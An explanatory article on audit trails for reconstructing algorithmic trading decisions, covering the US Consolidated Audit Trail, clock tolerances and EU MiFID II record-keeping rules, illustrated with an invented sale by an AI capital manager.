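# Audit trails and the reconstruction of algorithmic trading decisions

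## What is an audit trail, and what does reconstructing a trading decision mean?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events that an organization keeps so that someone other than the person or system that acted can check what happened. Accountants and computer engineers both use the term. SNIA's *audit trail*, a dictionary entry from a data storage trade association, says the record must enable "the reconstruction and examination of a sequence of events". NIST's *audit log*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has more legal wording in one definition, "documentary evidence of specific events". NIST's *Audit Trails*, a handbook chapter, distinguishes the trail, which is the series of records, from auditing, which is the work people do with those records.

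Reconstruction, one part of that work, means using records to establish what happened, which system acted, what information it acted on and why. In securities markets, a loss, a complaint or an unexplained price move usually prompts the reconstruction, and the request may come from a regulator, an exchange or the firm's own auditor.

For several decades, US regulators got trading records by sending brokers questionnaires called blue sheets, after the color of the paper. The system went electronic in the late 1980s and is still in use. According to the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a request for comment from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), blue sheets cover only executed trades, so they don't record orders that a trader places and then cancels. This is a serious gap because some kinds of manipulation, such as spoofing, involve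 placing orders with no intention of letting them execute. A fuller trail therefore follows the whole order lifecycle, from creation through routing and changes to execution or cancellation. The US version is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of order and trade events in listed stocks, over-the-counter stocks and listed options.

### One sale and the records it leaves

In an invented example, a public fund uses an AI capital manager, an AI system that decides how to invest the fund's money and issues the orders. The manager decides to sell 2,000,000 shares of one company. If the fund showed the market the whole order at once, the price would probably drop before much of it sold. So the fund sends a broker one large instruction, the parent order, and the broker's algorithm splits it into 400 child orders of 5,000 shares each. If the algorithm spreads them evenly over a US trading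 day of six and a half hours, it sends one every 58.5 seconds.

Five organizations end up holding part of the story.

| Step | Who holds the record | What the record covers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and instruction | Fund | The parent order, any approval, and whatever the fund logged about the manager's inputs and settings | Anything the fund did not log |
| Splitting and routing | Broker | The parent order and each child order, with its route, changes, cancellation or execution | The reason for the sale |
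| Matching with buyers | Exchange | Each child order that arrived there and each execution | The parent order and, usually, the fund's name |
| Clearing | Clearing house | The trades that each clearing firm must settle | Orders that never traded |
| Settlement and safekeeping | Custodian | Shares delivered, cash received, shares remaining | Everything about how the sale came about |

The links between these records are less exact than they appear in the table. A broker normally pools executions in an average-price account and then allocates shares from the pool to customers, as the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the National Market System Plan* (2016) explains. If the broker was selling the same stock for two funds that day, there may be no true answer to which execution belonged to which fund. The exchanges argued that forcing a one-to-one match afterward would be misleading.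 The SEC was less sure, because brokers probably already keep records to show that each customer got a fair price, and an investigator might be able to use those records to work out how the shares were allocated.

Records further down the chain contain less detail. The daily report that regulators get from the US clearing house for stocks gives the number of trades and the volume in each security, sorted by clearing firm, with no customer names. The custodian, the bank that holds the fund's securities, sees the shares leave and the cash arrive. Under a law the EU adopted in October 2025, this exchange, called settlement, must happen no later than one business day after the trade, according to the European Parliament's *Securities settlement in the EU and central securities depositories (CSDs)* (2025).

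The invented sale is exactly large enough to require the fund to register with the SEC as a large trader. US rules require this of anyone with investment discretion over accounts that trade two million shares of exchange-listed securities, or $20 million worth, in a day. The fund must also give its brokers an identification number, which lets regulators pull together its trades across several brokers. The number identifies the trader but provides no information about the software that made the decision.

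### Six questions about one decision

"Reconstructing the decision" can mean at least six different things, and the records that answer one question may be useless for another.

1. What happened? The answer is a list of 400 child orders with their times, prices, changes and cancellations. Broker and exchange records are at their best here.
2. Who acted? Some legal person gave the instruction, and someone may or may not have approved it. An investigator also wants to know whether the sale was within the manager's authority.
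3. Which system and version acted? A model version is one fixed set of a model's learned numbers, together with the prompt, tools and settings in force. If the fund's staff reworded the prompt on Tuesday, a different version was trading on Wednesday, even though the underlying model had not changed.
4. What did it know? "Knew" is shorthand for the information that had reached the system before it decided: prices, news, the fund's holdings, its own stored notes.
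5. Why did it act? A language model will supply a rationale, its own explanation for the decision. Whether that explanation is true is a separate matter.
6. Would it act the same way again? Replay means running the system again under stated conditions and comparing the result with the original record.

An investigator could know exactly what happened without knowing why. Suppose a forged news story about the company appeared an hour before the sale. The market records would look the same whether the AI manager sold because of the story or because the holding had grown too large for the portfolio. A log of the manager's inputs would prove that the story was available, but not that it affected the decision. Replaying the decision could provide better evidence. If the manager sells with the story among its inputs and holds when someone removes it, the story probably caused the sale. That inference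 requires the manager to behave consistently enough that a changed result can be attributed to the missing story, so finding out why it sold depends partly on whether its decisions can be repeated.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, sets out the general standard for finance that someone who did not make a decision must be able to trace it back to the information that existed at the time. Its basic test is whether a reviewer can recover, from the records alone, the decision's inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. The survey's description of what an audit has to establish adds the reasons for the decision, whether it can be repeated and whether it was authorized. The most demanding part of the test is that the reviewer can use only the records, so an explanation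 that the agent composes afterwards, when someone asks, does not count.

### Why the clocks have to agree

Nearly all of these questions depend on the order of events, such as whether the news arrived before the decision, or whether the price fell before the fund sold or because it sold. Investigators work out the order by comparing timestamps, which are only as accurate as the clocks that produced them. Even a clock that records time to the microsecond can be wrong by a twentieth of a second.

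The US tolerances appear in the CAT NMS Plan's *What are the CAT clock synchronization standards for CAT Reporters?*, official guidance under the agreement that governs CAT. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of NIST's time. Exchanges must stay within 100 microseconds, a limit 500 times tighter, while clocks used only for manual orders may be off by up to one second. Brokers must also log each synchronization and its result. The exchanges expect them to synchronize every business day before the market opens, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *What clock synchronization procedures are required to comply with the CAT NMS*.

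Now suppose the fund's broker stamps one child order at 10:15:00.000, and a different broker stamps another customer's sell order in the same stock 30 milliseconds later. Each clock may be up to 50 milliseconds fast or slow, so the fund's order left between 50 milliseconds before 10:15 and 50 milliseconds after, and the other order left between 20 milliseconds before 10:15 and 80 milliseconds after. The second seller's order may have left up to 70 milliseconds before the fund's or up to 130 milliseconds after it, so we can't tell from the two timestamps whether the second seller reacted to the fund or got in ahead of it.

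In general, two timestamps show which event came first only when the gap between them exceeds the sum of the two clocks' tolerances. That sum is 100 milliseconds for two brokers, 50.1 for a broker and an exchange, and 0.2 for two exchanges. A 30-millisecond gap is therefore long enough only when both timestamps come from exchanges. An investigator may be able to tell from the exchanges' timestamps which order arrived first, but not which was sent first.

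When the SEC published the draft CAT plan in 2016, it estimated what share of market events investigators could put in order at various clock tolerances. It counted an event as sortable if its timestamp was at least twice the tolerance away from that of any event on another venue. It also estimated what it would cost to require tighter clocks on every broker system.

| Clock tolerance | Unrelated stock orders that can be sequenced | Unrelated option orders that can be sequenced | Extra set-up cost to brokers | Extra yearly cost to brokers |
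|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 7.84% | 18.83% | – | – |
| 5 milliseconds | 16.51% | 35.54% | $229 million | $38 million |
| 1 millisecond | 22.08% | 50.70% | $446 million | $50 million |
| 100 microseconds | 42.47% | 78.42% | $688 million | $106 million |

The draft would have allowed everybody's clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds. Kara Stein, then an SEC commissioner, objected that this was "like requiring police officers to travel by foot" while the rest of the world went by supersonic jet, as Markets Media's *CAT Moves from Theory To Reality* (2016) reported. The exchanges now have the tighter limit, but brokers are still allowed 50 milliseconds. After a survey of the industry, the exchanges concluded in the CAT NMS Plan's *Clock Synchronization Assessment* (2017) that no change was necessary or appropriate. Trading volumes have since grown well past what the SEC expected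 in 2016, so clocks accurate to 50 milliseconds can probably put a smaller share of orders in sequence today than they could then.

The 7.84 percent figure concerns unrelated orders, so it matters less when investigating a single sale. All 400 child orders come from one broker's system, and if a single clock stamps them, their sequence is reliable even when that clock is wrong. Related events also have a logical order, since an exchange cannot execute an order before receiving it. The figure becomes a problem when investigators need to determine how the fund's sale interacted with everyone else's trading.

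European rules set the required timestamp accuracy according to the kind of trading a firm does. They also cover where in the system the timestamp is applied, because the time recorded when an order leaves the algorithm and the time recorded when it leaves the building can differ by more than the clock error. Since March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) has required trading venues and the firms that trade on them to identify the exact point at which they apply a timestamp and to show that this point stays the same. The regulation also notes that a venue may receive several thousand orders a second.

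A fund that trades through a broker generally falls outside both sets of clock rules, so the times when the AI manager read a news story and decided to sell come from whatever clock the fund uses. For a manager that takes seconds or minutes to decide, an error of 50 milliseconds matters far less than whether the fund logged those two times at all.

### What existing rules take for granted

The software in the invented sale could be one of several kinds. A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The broker's splitting program might be one, with instructions to sell 5,000 shares every 58.5 seconds and pause if the price falls by more than one percent. Anyone with the code and the inputs can work out what it will do.

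Training a model adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit past examples, such as how far prices fell after earlier large sales. A reviewer can copy the weights and run the model again, but won't find a reason for its decision written in them.

The fund's AI manager is a language-model agent, which is software that lets a large language model look things up, keep notes and use tools such as an order-entry system. A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece. It commonly chooses each piece by sampling, or picking at random according to probabilities it computes, so two runs on the same inputs can differ. Ren and colleagues report that language-model agents now read market data, write investment theses, size positions and place orders, some of them with real money.

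Rule-makers did not have such agents in mind. Ren and colleagues looked at the detailed EU rules for firms that trade by algorithm (RTS 6), the guidance on model risk that US bank supervisors used until April 2026, broker record-keeping rules, and order audit trails. They argue that all of these rest on three assumptions. The assumptions are their interpretation, not wording from the rules, but they are useful because each supports the answer to a different question about the sale.

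The first assumption is that the logic behind a decision is written down and open to inspection, so an investigator can find out why the system sold by reading the rule. The AI manager has no such rule. It generates a rationale in the same way as the rest of its text. Trained models had already weakened this assumption before agents were introduced, so the change is less abrupt than the survey suggests. Unlike agents, however, those models do not produce plausible-sounding explanations for their decisions.

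The system's state can include more than the firm's book, meaning its record of positions and cash. Staff reconcile the book every day against outside records, but this doesn't check everything the system carried over from the day before. Suppose the AI manager had written itself a note two weeks before the sale: "main supplier in trouble, reduce on strength." The note shaped the decision but appears in no ledger. The reconciliation would still pass, because the fund's holdings would match the custodian's.

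The third assumption is that once a firm has tested and approved a version, identical inputs will keep producing identical decisions until the firm deliberately replaces that version. Both testing before deployment and replay afterwards rely on this. Sampling can undermine the assumption because it can make a model produce different outputs from the same input. Many funds would also rent their model from a vendor, who can update a hosted model without the fund changing anything, so the version that makes a trade may not be the one the fund tested.

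Ren and colleagues write that language-model agents break each of these assumptions. "Strain" may be the safer word, since how badly each one fails depends partly on how the fund builds its manager. A fund could restore much of the second and third assumptions by running its own frozen copy of a model and clearing the notes between decisions, but the manager would then remember nothing and improve only when someone replaced it. The first assumption would still fail, because a frozen model's weights are not a written rule.

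## What does the US Consolidated Audit Trail record?

CAT records orders, so its entries depend very little on how a trader reached a decision. Orders from a fixed-rule algorithm, a trained model and a person phoning a broker all produce the same kinds of entry: the broker received the order, sent it somewhere, changed it, canceled it or got it filled. Investigators can therefore use CAT to examine almost any trader, including an AI capital manager, but they need other sources to find out why the trader placed an order.

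### From blue sheets to a single database

Regulators use blue sheets to find out who bought or sold a stock. For each customer trade, the broker reports the price, amount and account, along with the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer. The SEC wrote these fields into a rule in 2001. Investigators can't use blue sheets to connect a trade to the order behind it.

Two later systems did record orders, and both resulted from legal settlements. In 1996 a settled SEC case required the National Association of Securities Dealers, the industry body that oversaw US brokers, to build the Order Audit Trail System (OATS) for stocks listed on Nasdaq. The association, now the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), extended OATS to over-the-counter stocks and then to all listed stocks. In 2000 a similar settlement required a group of options exchanges to build the Consolidated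 Options Audit Trail System (COATS).

| System | Dates | What it covers | What investigators could not link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sheets | Electronic since the late 1980s, still in use | Executed trades, with customer names | A trade to its order, or to orders the customer canceled |
| OATS | Ordered in 1996, retired in 2021 | Orders and trades in stocks | Stock orders to options orders, or to some exchanges' own records |
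| COATS | Ordered in 2000 | Orders, quotes and trades on options exchanges | Options orders to stock orders |
| CAT | Plan approved in 2016, complete in 2024 | Orders, quotes and trades in stocks and listed options | Orders to trading in futures or Treasury bonds |

FINRA tried to fill the gap between OATS and the exchanges by adding order and trade data from exchanges that had hired it to do regulatory work. Even so, the SEC found that combining data from across the whole market was slow and prone to error. Two databases can be joined reliably only if they share a field that identifies the order, and often they didn't. The invented sale would have been hard to reconstruct because its 400 child orders are all for 5,000 shares of the same stock. Without a shared identifier, an investigator would have had to match them by time and price, using clocks that disagreed.

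The SEC proposed a single consolidated audit trail (CAT), under what became Rule 613, on May 26, 2010, according to its history of the rule, *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. US stock prices had crashed suddenly twenty days earlier. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and left the exchanges and FINRA to design the system together. It approved their plan in 2016, and brokers joined in five phases starting in 2020. In July 2024, the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that CAT was complete.

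### How separate reports become one order

Each firm reports to CAT only the order events it handled, and a central database links them into the order's history. FINRA CAT, a subsidiary of FINRA, runs the database as a contractor to the exchanges.

The plan calls the joining method a daisy chain. Every firm gives an order its own identifier, and when one firm passes an order to another, both report an identifier that they have in common. For the first child order in the invented sale, with made-up labels, the chain would look like this:

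1. The broker receives the fund's instruction to sell 2,000,000 shares. It labels this parent order P and reports the receipt.
2. The broker's algorithm creates a child order for 5,000 shares. The broker labels it C1 and reports that it came from P.
3. The broker sends C1 to an exchange under a routing label, R1, and reports that it did so.
4. The exchange reports that it received R1 from this broker, and gives the order its own label, E1.
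5. The exchange finds a buyer and reports that E1 traded.

The database can now work backward from E1 to R1, from R1 to C1, and from C1 to P. It gives all five events the same CAT-Order-ID. If each of the 400 child orders trades in one piece and the broker changes none of them, the record has 1 + (4 × 400) = 1,601 events. An investigator who starts with a single odd trade at 2:10 p.m. can trace it to the parent order and the other 399 children. The record would also include any children the broker had canceled.

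The method fails wherever two labels don't match, and somebody has to notice the mismatch and fix it. Suppose the broker reports that it sent the seventeenth child order as R17, while the exchange reports receiving R17X. The exchange's two events for that order can't be linked to the broker's report, so the record seems to show that the fund sold 1,995,000 shares and that another 5,000 left the broker and never arrived anywhere.

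The 2016 plan set a timetable for doing so. For a sale on a Monday, the broker's reports were due by 8 a.m. Eastern time on Tuesday, and the database had to make a first attempt at the links and return any errors by noon that day. The broker then had until 8 a.m. on Thursday to correct them, and regulators got the corrected record by 8 a.m. the following Monday. In March 2026 the SEC allowed the exchanges to relax the processing deadlines, according to regalert.today's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026).

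CAT was never a live feed, though some people think it should be. In *Webform Comments from Christine Morton*, Morton (2026), a retail investor, asked the SEC for real-time reporting and for the names of firms with high error rates. Faster reporting would matter a great deal to anyone trying to stop a malfunctioning AI manager within hours. For an investigation that starts months later, a few days' delay makes almost no difference, and accurate links matter much more.

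Some links are hard to make even when everyone reports correctly. A broker sometimes handles a customer's order by creating an order in its own name, filling that, and then passing the shares or cash to the customer. To link the two orders, the broker's systems for customer orders and for its own orders have to share information, and at some firms they don't. The SEC gave such firms a temporary exemption and then extended it to July 31, 2025, as PolicyRisk's *SEC Gives Traders Six-Month Break from Audit Trail Hassles* (2025) describes. The SEC was still inviting comments on this kind of linkage in April 2026.

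In the invented sale, that gap would fall between the parent order and all 400 child orders. An investigator would see a customer's order to sell 2,000,000 shares and, separately, sell orders from the broker totaling 2,000,000 shares. The investigator could reasonably conclude that they belonged together, unless the broker was also selling the same stock for other customers that day.

### Finding the customer

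A CAT-Order-ID covers one order as one broker received it. If the fund had given half the sale to a second broker, there would be two parent orders with two CAT-Order-IDs, although the AI manager had made one decision. Investigators could link both orders to the fund using the CAT Customer ID, a code that lets them follow one customer across brokers, accounts and markets. They would have to infer that the orders came from the same decision, but two large orders in one stock a few seconds apart would leave little doubt.

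CAT no longer records customers' names alongside the code. The 2016 plan required CAT to hold a good deal of personal information, but the SEC has since removed that requirement in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting individuals' Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of individuals in the United States. *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), which the SEC issued on January 13, made both changes permanent. It also let the exchanges drop the names and addresses of foreign individuals and legal entities and delete customer details they had already collected.

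So an investigator looking at the invented sale today would find a code and have to ask the broker whose it was. Brokers still hold the names and must hand them over, either when asked directly or through the blue sheets. This is one reason the blue sheets are still in use, though CAT might have been expected to replace them.

Large-trader reporting also uses the blue sheets. The fund in the example had to register because of one day's trading, but trading 20 million shares, or $200 million worth, in a month also triggers registration. The rule also covers customers who should have registered but haven't, if a broker knows or has reason to know that they are large traders.

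When the SEC asks brokers for a large trader's records, it gets only executed trades. An investigator may therefore need both the large-trader number, to identify the fund and find its trades, and CAT, to see the orders around them.

### What the trail leaves out

The exchanges, FINRA and their member brokers report to CAT. A fund manager normally isn't one of these, so the trail starts when the broker receives the order. If the AI manager first proposed selling 3,000,000 shares, then reduced this to 2,000,000 after a member of staff objected, CAT would record the order for 2,000,000 shares but not the original proposal or the objection. A trading firm that is itself a registered broker has to report from the moment it creates an order, so its trail starts a little earlier, but it still doesn't include the firm's reasons for creating the order.

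So better order reporting wouldn't tell investigators why a fund traded. The broker usually doesn't know the reason, and it doesn't know which model version the fund was running. A broker could mark an order as handled by an algorithm, but that would describe the program that split the 2,000,000 shares into smaller orders. The system that chose to sell them is at the fund, and the broker can't vouch for it.

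CAT also covers only listed stocks, listed options and over-the-counter stocks, not futures or Treasury bonds. If the AI manager sold the shares to buy Treasuries, CAT would show the sale but not the purchase that explained it. CAT would also miss any stock index futures the manager had sold ten minutes earlier to protect the fund against a fall in prices. An investigator with only the stock orders could misjudge both what the fund was trying to do and how much it stood to gain.

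CAT has to supply public market data on the best available quotes, reported trades and trading halts. The plan originally required CAT to link this data to the orders as well, but the SEC waived that requirement in 2025. To find the market price when the broker sent a particular child order, an investigator now has to match the two sets of records by time. This shows what prices the public could see, but only the fund's own logs could establish whether the AI manager had read them.

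CAT may also no longer hold older records. Rule 613 called for at least five years of searchable data, but since March 2026 the exchanges have been allowed to delete anything older than three years. Someone investigating the invented sale four years later might find nothing in CAT and would have to rely on any records the fund and its broker had kept under separate rules.

### Why it costs so much

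In 2016 the SEC expected CAT to take in 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, and to cost roughly $55.8 million a year to run. It took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million.

| | SEC's 2016 forecast | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion (2024) |
| Yearly cost | $55.8 million | Over $248 million (first 2025 budget) |
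| Cost per million records | About $3.80 | About $1.60 |

The last row is a rough calculation because it divides a 2025 budget by 2024 volumes, but it suggests that CAT's cost per record fell while the number of records grew more than tenfold. Options explain at least part of the growth. Brokers and exchanges constantly revise the prices they quote for thousands of contracts, and the number of options quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Volume far exceeded the original forecast, which raised the total cost. Several exchanges now want to trade for more hours each day, which would probably increase both volume and cost.

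Costs have since fallen. The exchanges approved a budget of about $156 million for 2026, still nearly three times the forecast. The March 2026 changes also capped spending and ended several reporting requirements. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports that some of the savings came from limiting functions that regulators rarely used. The SEC estimated the savings at $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, plus another $19.4 million to $24.1 million.

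The charge for any single trade is tiny. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) sets out a fee for May to December 2026, which the brokers on both sides of each trade pay. The rate is $0.000001 a share, and it should recover about two-thirds of CAT's budgeted costs, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE National Chips In Micro-Fees for Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The broker in the invented sale would owe $2 for the 2,000,000 shares, and the buyers' brokers would owe another $2 between them.

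Brokers have a stronger complaint about control. They pay most of CAT's bill but have no vote on the committee that runs it. Each exchange has one vote, as does FINRA, so a company that owns several exchanges gets several votes. Of the 27 members the SEC listed in April 2026, 21 belonged to four groups: Cboe, Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and MIAX. The SEC pointed out that a group's number of votes need not be related to its share of trading or of CAT's expenses.

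In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on funding CAT, in a case brought by the American Securities Association, a trade group for financial firms. The SEC issued an order on a revised funding model in March 2026, and the association challenged CAT's funding in the same court again that month. In a separate case in Texas, investors are disputing whether the SEC had the authority to require CAT.

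### The privacy dispute and the plan to replace Rule 613

Some critics object to CAT on security and privacy grounds, regardless of its cost. Chris Iacovella, who heads the American Securities Association, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). He complained that hackers working for foreign states could steal the data and that the US government can use it to watch people's investments without a warrant. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, had earlier described CAT as a step into "mass surveillance", according to GRIP, a compliance news service.

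The SEC's main response has been to remove customers' names from the audit trail. This addresses much of the first complaint, because a thief would now get codes instead of identities, although a large fund might still worry about someone studying years of its orders. It does less to address the second, because the government can still follow one coded customer across the whole market and needs only to ask a broker for the name. But it now has to make that request, which leaves a record and presumably makes casual browsing harder.

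CAT is the only source that gives regulators orders as well as trades across all the stock and options exchanges. Its supporters argue that without it, regulators would have to go back to joining separate databases by hand and would find it much harder to detect manipulation that relies on canceled orders or on trading in two markets at once.

On April 16, 2026, the SEC opened a general review, described in its *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), and asked, among other things, whether to replace CAT with something else. It received hundreds of comments. *Concept Release on CAT and Other Audit Trails and Data Sources* (2026), by SIFMA, the main trade association for US securities firms, called the review "long-overdue". Roland's *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (2026) reported that by August, Atkins was planning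 to rescind the 2012 rule and was looking into whether the SEC had the resources to oversee the system itself.

The formal proposal came on November 20, 2026. It would rescind Rule 613 and end the exchanges' joint responsibility for CAT. Under a new Rule 17a-26, exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same information directly to the SEC or to an organization it appoints, and Congress would pay for the system. Randall writes that the plan would cut annual costs by more than $100 million. That figure is hard to reconcile with a 2026 budget of $156 million, and most of the saving had probably already happened.

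Much of the industry supports the idea. SIFMA is in favor, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel had already told the SEC they supported funding from Congress. Nasdaq and Cboe also want every exchange to have equal access to the data, because exchanges use it to police their own markets.

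The American Securities Association welcomed the proposal too, which is a little surprising, because moving the database into the government would not obviously reduce government surveillance. The association may want the SEC to have to defend the cost to Congress each year. But that would also expose the audit trail to budget fights unrelated to markets, and a lapse in funding could leave gaps in the record.

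The proposal would change little about how trades can be reconstructed. Most of the brokers' clocks would keep their present 50-millisecond tolerance, though firms would have to recheck them during the trading day and keep the logs for at least three years. Exchanges, FINRA and brokers would still be responsible for reporting, so a fund that trades through a broker would still report nothing to the trail about how it made its decisions. The SEC is taking comments until January 25, 2027 and has not said when it will decide.

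## What must trading firms in Europe keep about their algorithms?

Unlike CAT, European rules require trade reports to include a code that identifies the algorithm behind the trade. Germany was the first to take this approach, in its High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013, which required traders on German exchanges to mark each order that an algorithm generated and identify the algorithm. The EU adopted much the same approach in MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, which has applied since January 2018.

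MiFID II has a companion regulation, MiFIR, and a large set of detailed rules called regulatory technical standards (RTS). The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, drafts these standards and the European Commission adopts them. Four matter most for reconstructing a trade: RTS 6 on firms that trade by algorithm, RTS 22 on the reports firms make of their trades, RTS 24 on the order data that exchanges and other trading venues keep, and a standard on clocks.

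### Tests, changes and the yearly report

Under Article 17 of MiFID II, a firm that trades by algorithm must tell its national regulator, which can then ask for a description of the firm's strategies, the limits on its systems, its main controls and its tests. The firm must keep enough records for the regulator to check that it is complying. Article 17 gives little detail on what those records should contain. The specific requirements are in RTS 6 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*).

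A person chosen by senior management must authorize a trading algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. The firm must also test the algorithm outside the live market, check that it works with the exchange's systems, and set limits on prices, order sizes, positions and the number of venues it can send orders to.

Firms must also record when each material change to their trading software was made, who made it, who approved it and what kind of change it was. Suppose staff reworded the AI manager's prompt on Tuesday and it sold the 2,000,000 shares on Wednesday. If the firm treats the prompt as part of its software, the entry might give Tuesday's date, two names and the words "prompt reworded to give more weight to supplier risk." An investigator would learn that a new version had made the sale, and whom to ask about it. But the rule would not require the entry to include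 the old prompt or the new one.

Once a year, the firm must review its algorithms, controls and compliance. Its risk staff write a validation report, which internal auditors check and senior management approves. The firm must also show that its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These requirements help a supervisor judge whether a firm is well run, but they are less useful for explaining a single trade, because the latest report could be eleven months old and an AI manager may have gone through dozens of versions since.

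The firm must also reconcile its trading logs with the records of its exchanges, brokers and clearing firms, which gives an investigator some reason to trust that the logs are complete. It needs a surveillance system that can "read, replay and analyse" past orders and trades. "Replay" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this subject. The system plays back the orders so that staff can look for manipulation, without rerunning the algorithm.

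### The most detailed order records

MiFIR requires every investment firm to keep records of all its orders and transactions, as ESMA's *Record-keeping obligations of HFT firms* (2017) explains. High-frequency firms must also record each order in a prescribed format immediately after sending it, and keep the record for five years.

The format has 63 fields. The first 28 describe the firm's initial decision or the client's order, and the other 35 record what happened next. The fields include the firm's own order number, the exchange's number for the same order, and a sequence number for every event, so investigators can match the firm's records to the exchange's without guessing. One field gives the exact time when the firm decided to deal. CAT has no equivalent field for a fund that trades through a broker.

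The invented sale would be far too slow to count as high-frequency trading. One EU test for that is an average of at least two messages a second in a single security on one venue, which would be 46,800 messages over the sale's six and a half hours. The sale needs only 400 orders. An AI manager that takes minutes over each decision would almost never reach the threshold. The EU therefore requires the most detailed records for the fastest trading, which probably involves the least deliberation to reconstruct.

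Under RTS 24, venues keep their own order data for at least five years and give it to regulators on request. The data covers both executed and canceled orders. It also includes codes, supplied by the venue's members, that identify the client and the person or algorithm behind each order. If a broker has pooled several clients' orders, however, the client field contains only "AGGR" (aggregated). And if the broker spread the 400 child orders over three venues, regulators would have to combine data from all three.

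### Two algorithm codes in one trade report

Investment firms report their trades to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. RTS 22, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), lists what goes in the report. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision. Field 59 identifies the one that decided how to carry it out, for example by choosing the venue. The Commission requires both because either one might be responsible for market abuse.

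The firm creates its own algorithm identifiers. Each identifier must be unique to the set of code or trading strategy that makes up the algorithm, and the firm must use it consistently for that algorithm or version. It must also be unique over time, so the firm can't reuse a retired algorithm's identifier for a new algorithm.

Suppose the invented sale takes place in Paris and an investment firm runs the AI manager for the fund, under a mandate to trade without asking first. The firm calls the manager AICM-07, and the broker calls its order-splitting program SLICE-3. If the firm sends the broker the required details with the order, the broker's reports will show AICM-07 in field 57 and SLICE-3 in field 59.

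With these two codes, a regulator could quickly find every trade that AICM-07 had decided on, in any stock, and check whether the sale fitted a pattern. It could also separate the decision to sell from the way the broker carried out the sale. If 300 of the child orders had gone out in ten minutes and pushed the price down, the regulator would suspect SLICE-3 first and ask the broker about it before asking the firm.

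But an algorithm identifier is only a name, and doesn't preserve the algorithm's code, the model's weights, the prompt or the notes the manager had written to itself. Someone who finds AICM-07 in a report two years later can ask the firm for that system, but the firm may have overwritten it.

It isn't clear that a new version needs a new identifier. The first condition refers to a "set of code or trading strategy", so a firm could argue that Tuesday's rewording left the strategy unchanged and keep using AICM-07. Another firm might issue a new identifier for every edit to the prompt. Both readings seem defensible, so an identifier could cover one version at one firm and fifty at another.

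Because firms make up their own codes, the codes also can't show when several firms are using the same model. If twenty firms rented one company's language model and all sold the same stock within an hour, their reports would contain twenty unrelated identifiers. The field also has room for only one decision-maker. If the AI manager proposed selling 3,000,000 shares and an employee cut that to 2,000,000, the firm would have to enter either the employee or the algorithm.

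When an order passes from one firm to another, reports on the same chain can contain different execution codes. In an ESMA example, one report has the code for a person or algorithm at the first firm, another has the code for the second firm's execution algorithm, and a third has the placeholder NORE, which means that someone outside the reporting firm made the choice. An investigator has to know which link in the chain each report covers.

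India ties its codes more closely to versions of an algorithm. Under a February 2025 circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India on retail investors' algorithms, the exchange approves each algorithm and issues the identifier that tags its orders. If users can't see an algorithm's logic, its provider must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on it. If the logic changes, the algorithm must be registered again. The research report isn't a copy of the software, but an investigator can see from a new registration that the logic has changed.

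### When does a change count?

Both the identifiers and the change records depend on what a firm treats as an algorithm and what it treats as a material change. National regulators had been answering these questions differently, and ESMA tried to settle them in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* of February 26, 2026. The briefing isn't binding, and firms don't have to explain departures from it, but supervisors will probably use it as a checklist.

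ESMA defines an algorithm as a computerized set of instructions or rules that determines at least one feature of an order by itself, such as its timing, price or quantity. The AI manager very likely fits this definition, because it decides both whether to sell and how much. As a language model it doesn't follow written trading rules, but ESMA's examples of algorithmic trading include strategies driven by machine learning.

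Trading still counts as algorithmic if a person approves each order, because the computer has chosen the quantity. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity doesn't count, as long as no algorithm executes the trade either. The testing duties in RTS 6 exclude a pure decision-making algorithm if people execute its orders by hand, so a firm could avoid having to test the AI manager by having employees do this.

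ESMA counts a change as material if it may alter an algorithm's behavior, risk or compliance. Its examples include new decision rules, a different data supplier and the retraining of a machine-learning component. Rewording a prompt would surely qualify, since people do it to change the model's behavior. Firms must timestamp, approve and record every material change.

ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. An AI manager that keeps notes for itself could cause the same problem. If it writes five notes a day, it will have 1,250 after 250 trading days and may trade quite differently, although no single note looked like a software change. The warning seems to fit this case, but a firm could reasonably reply that the notes are data and its software hasn't changed.

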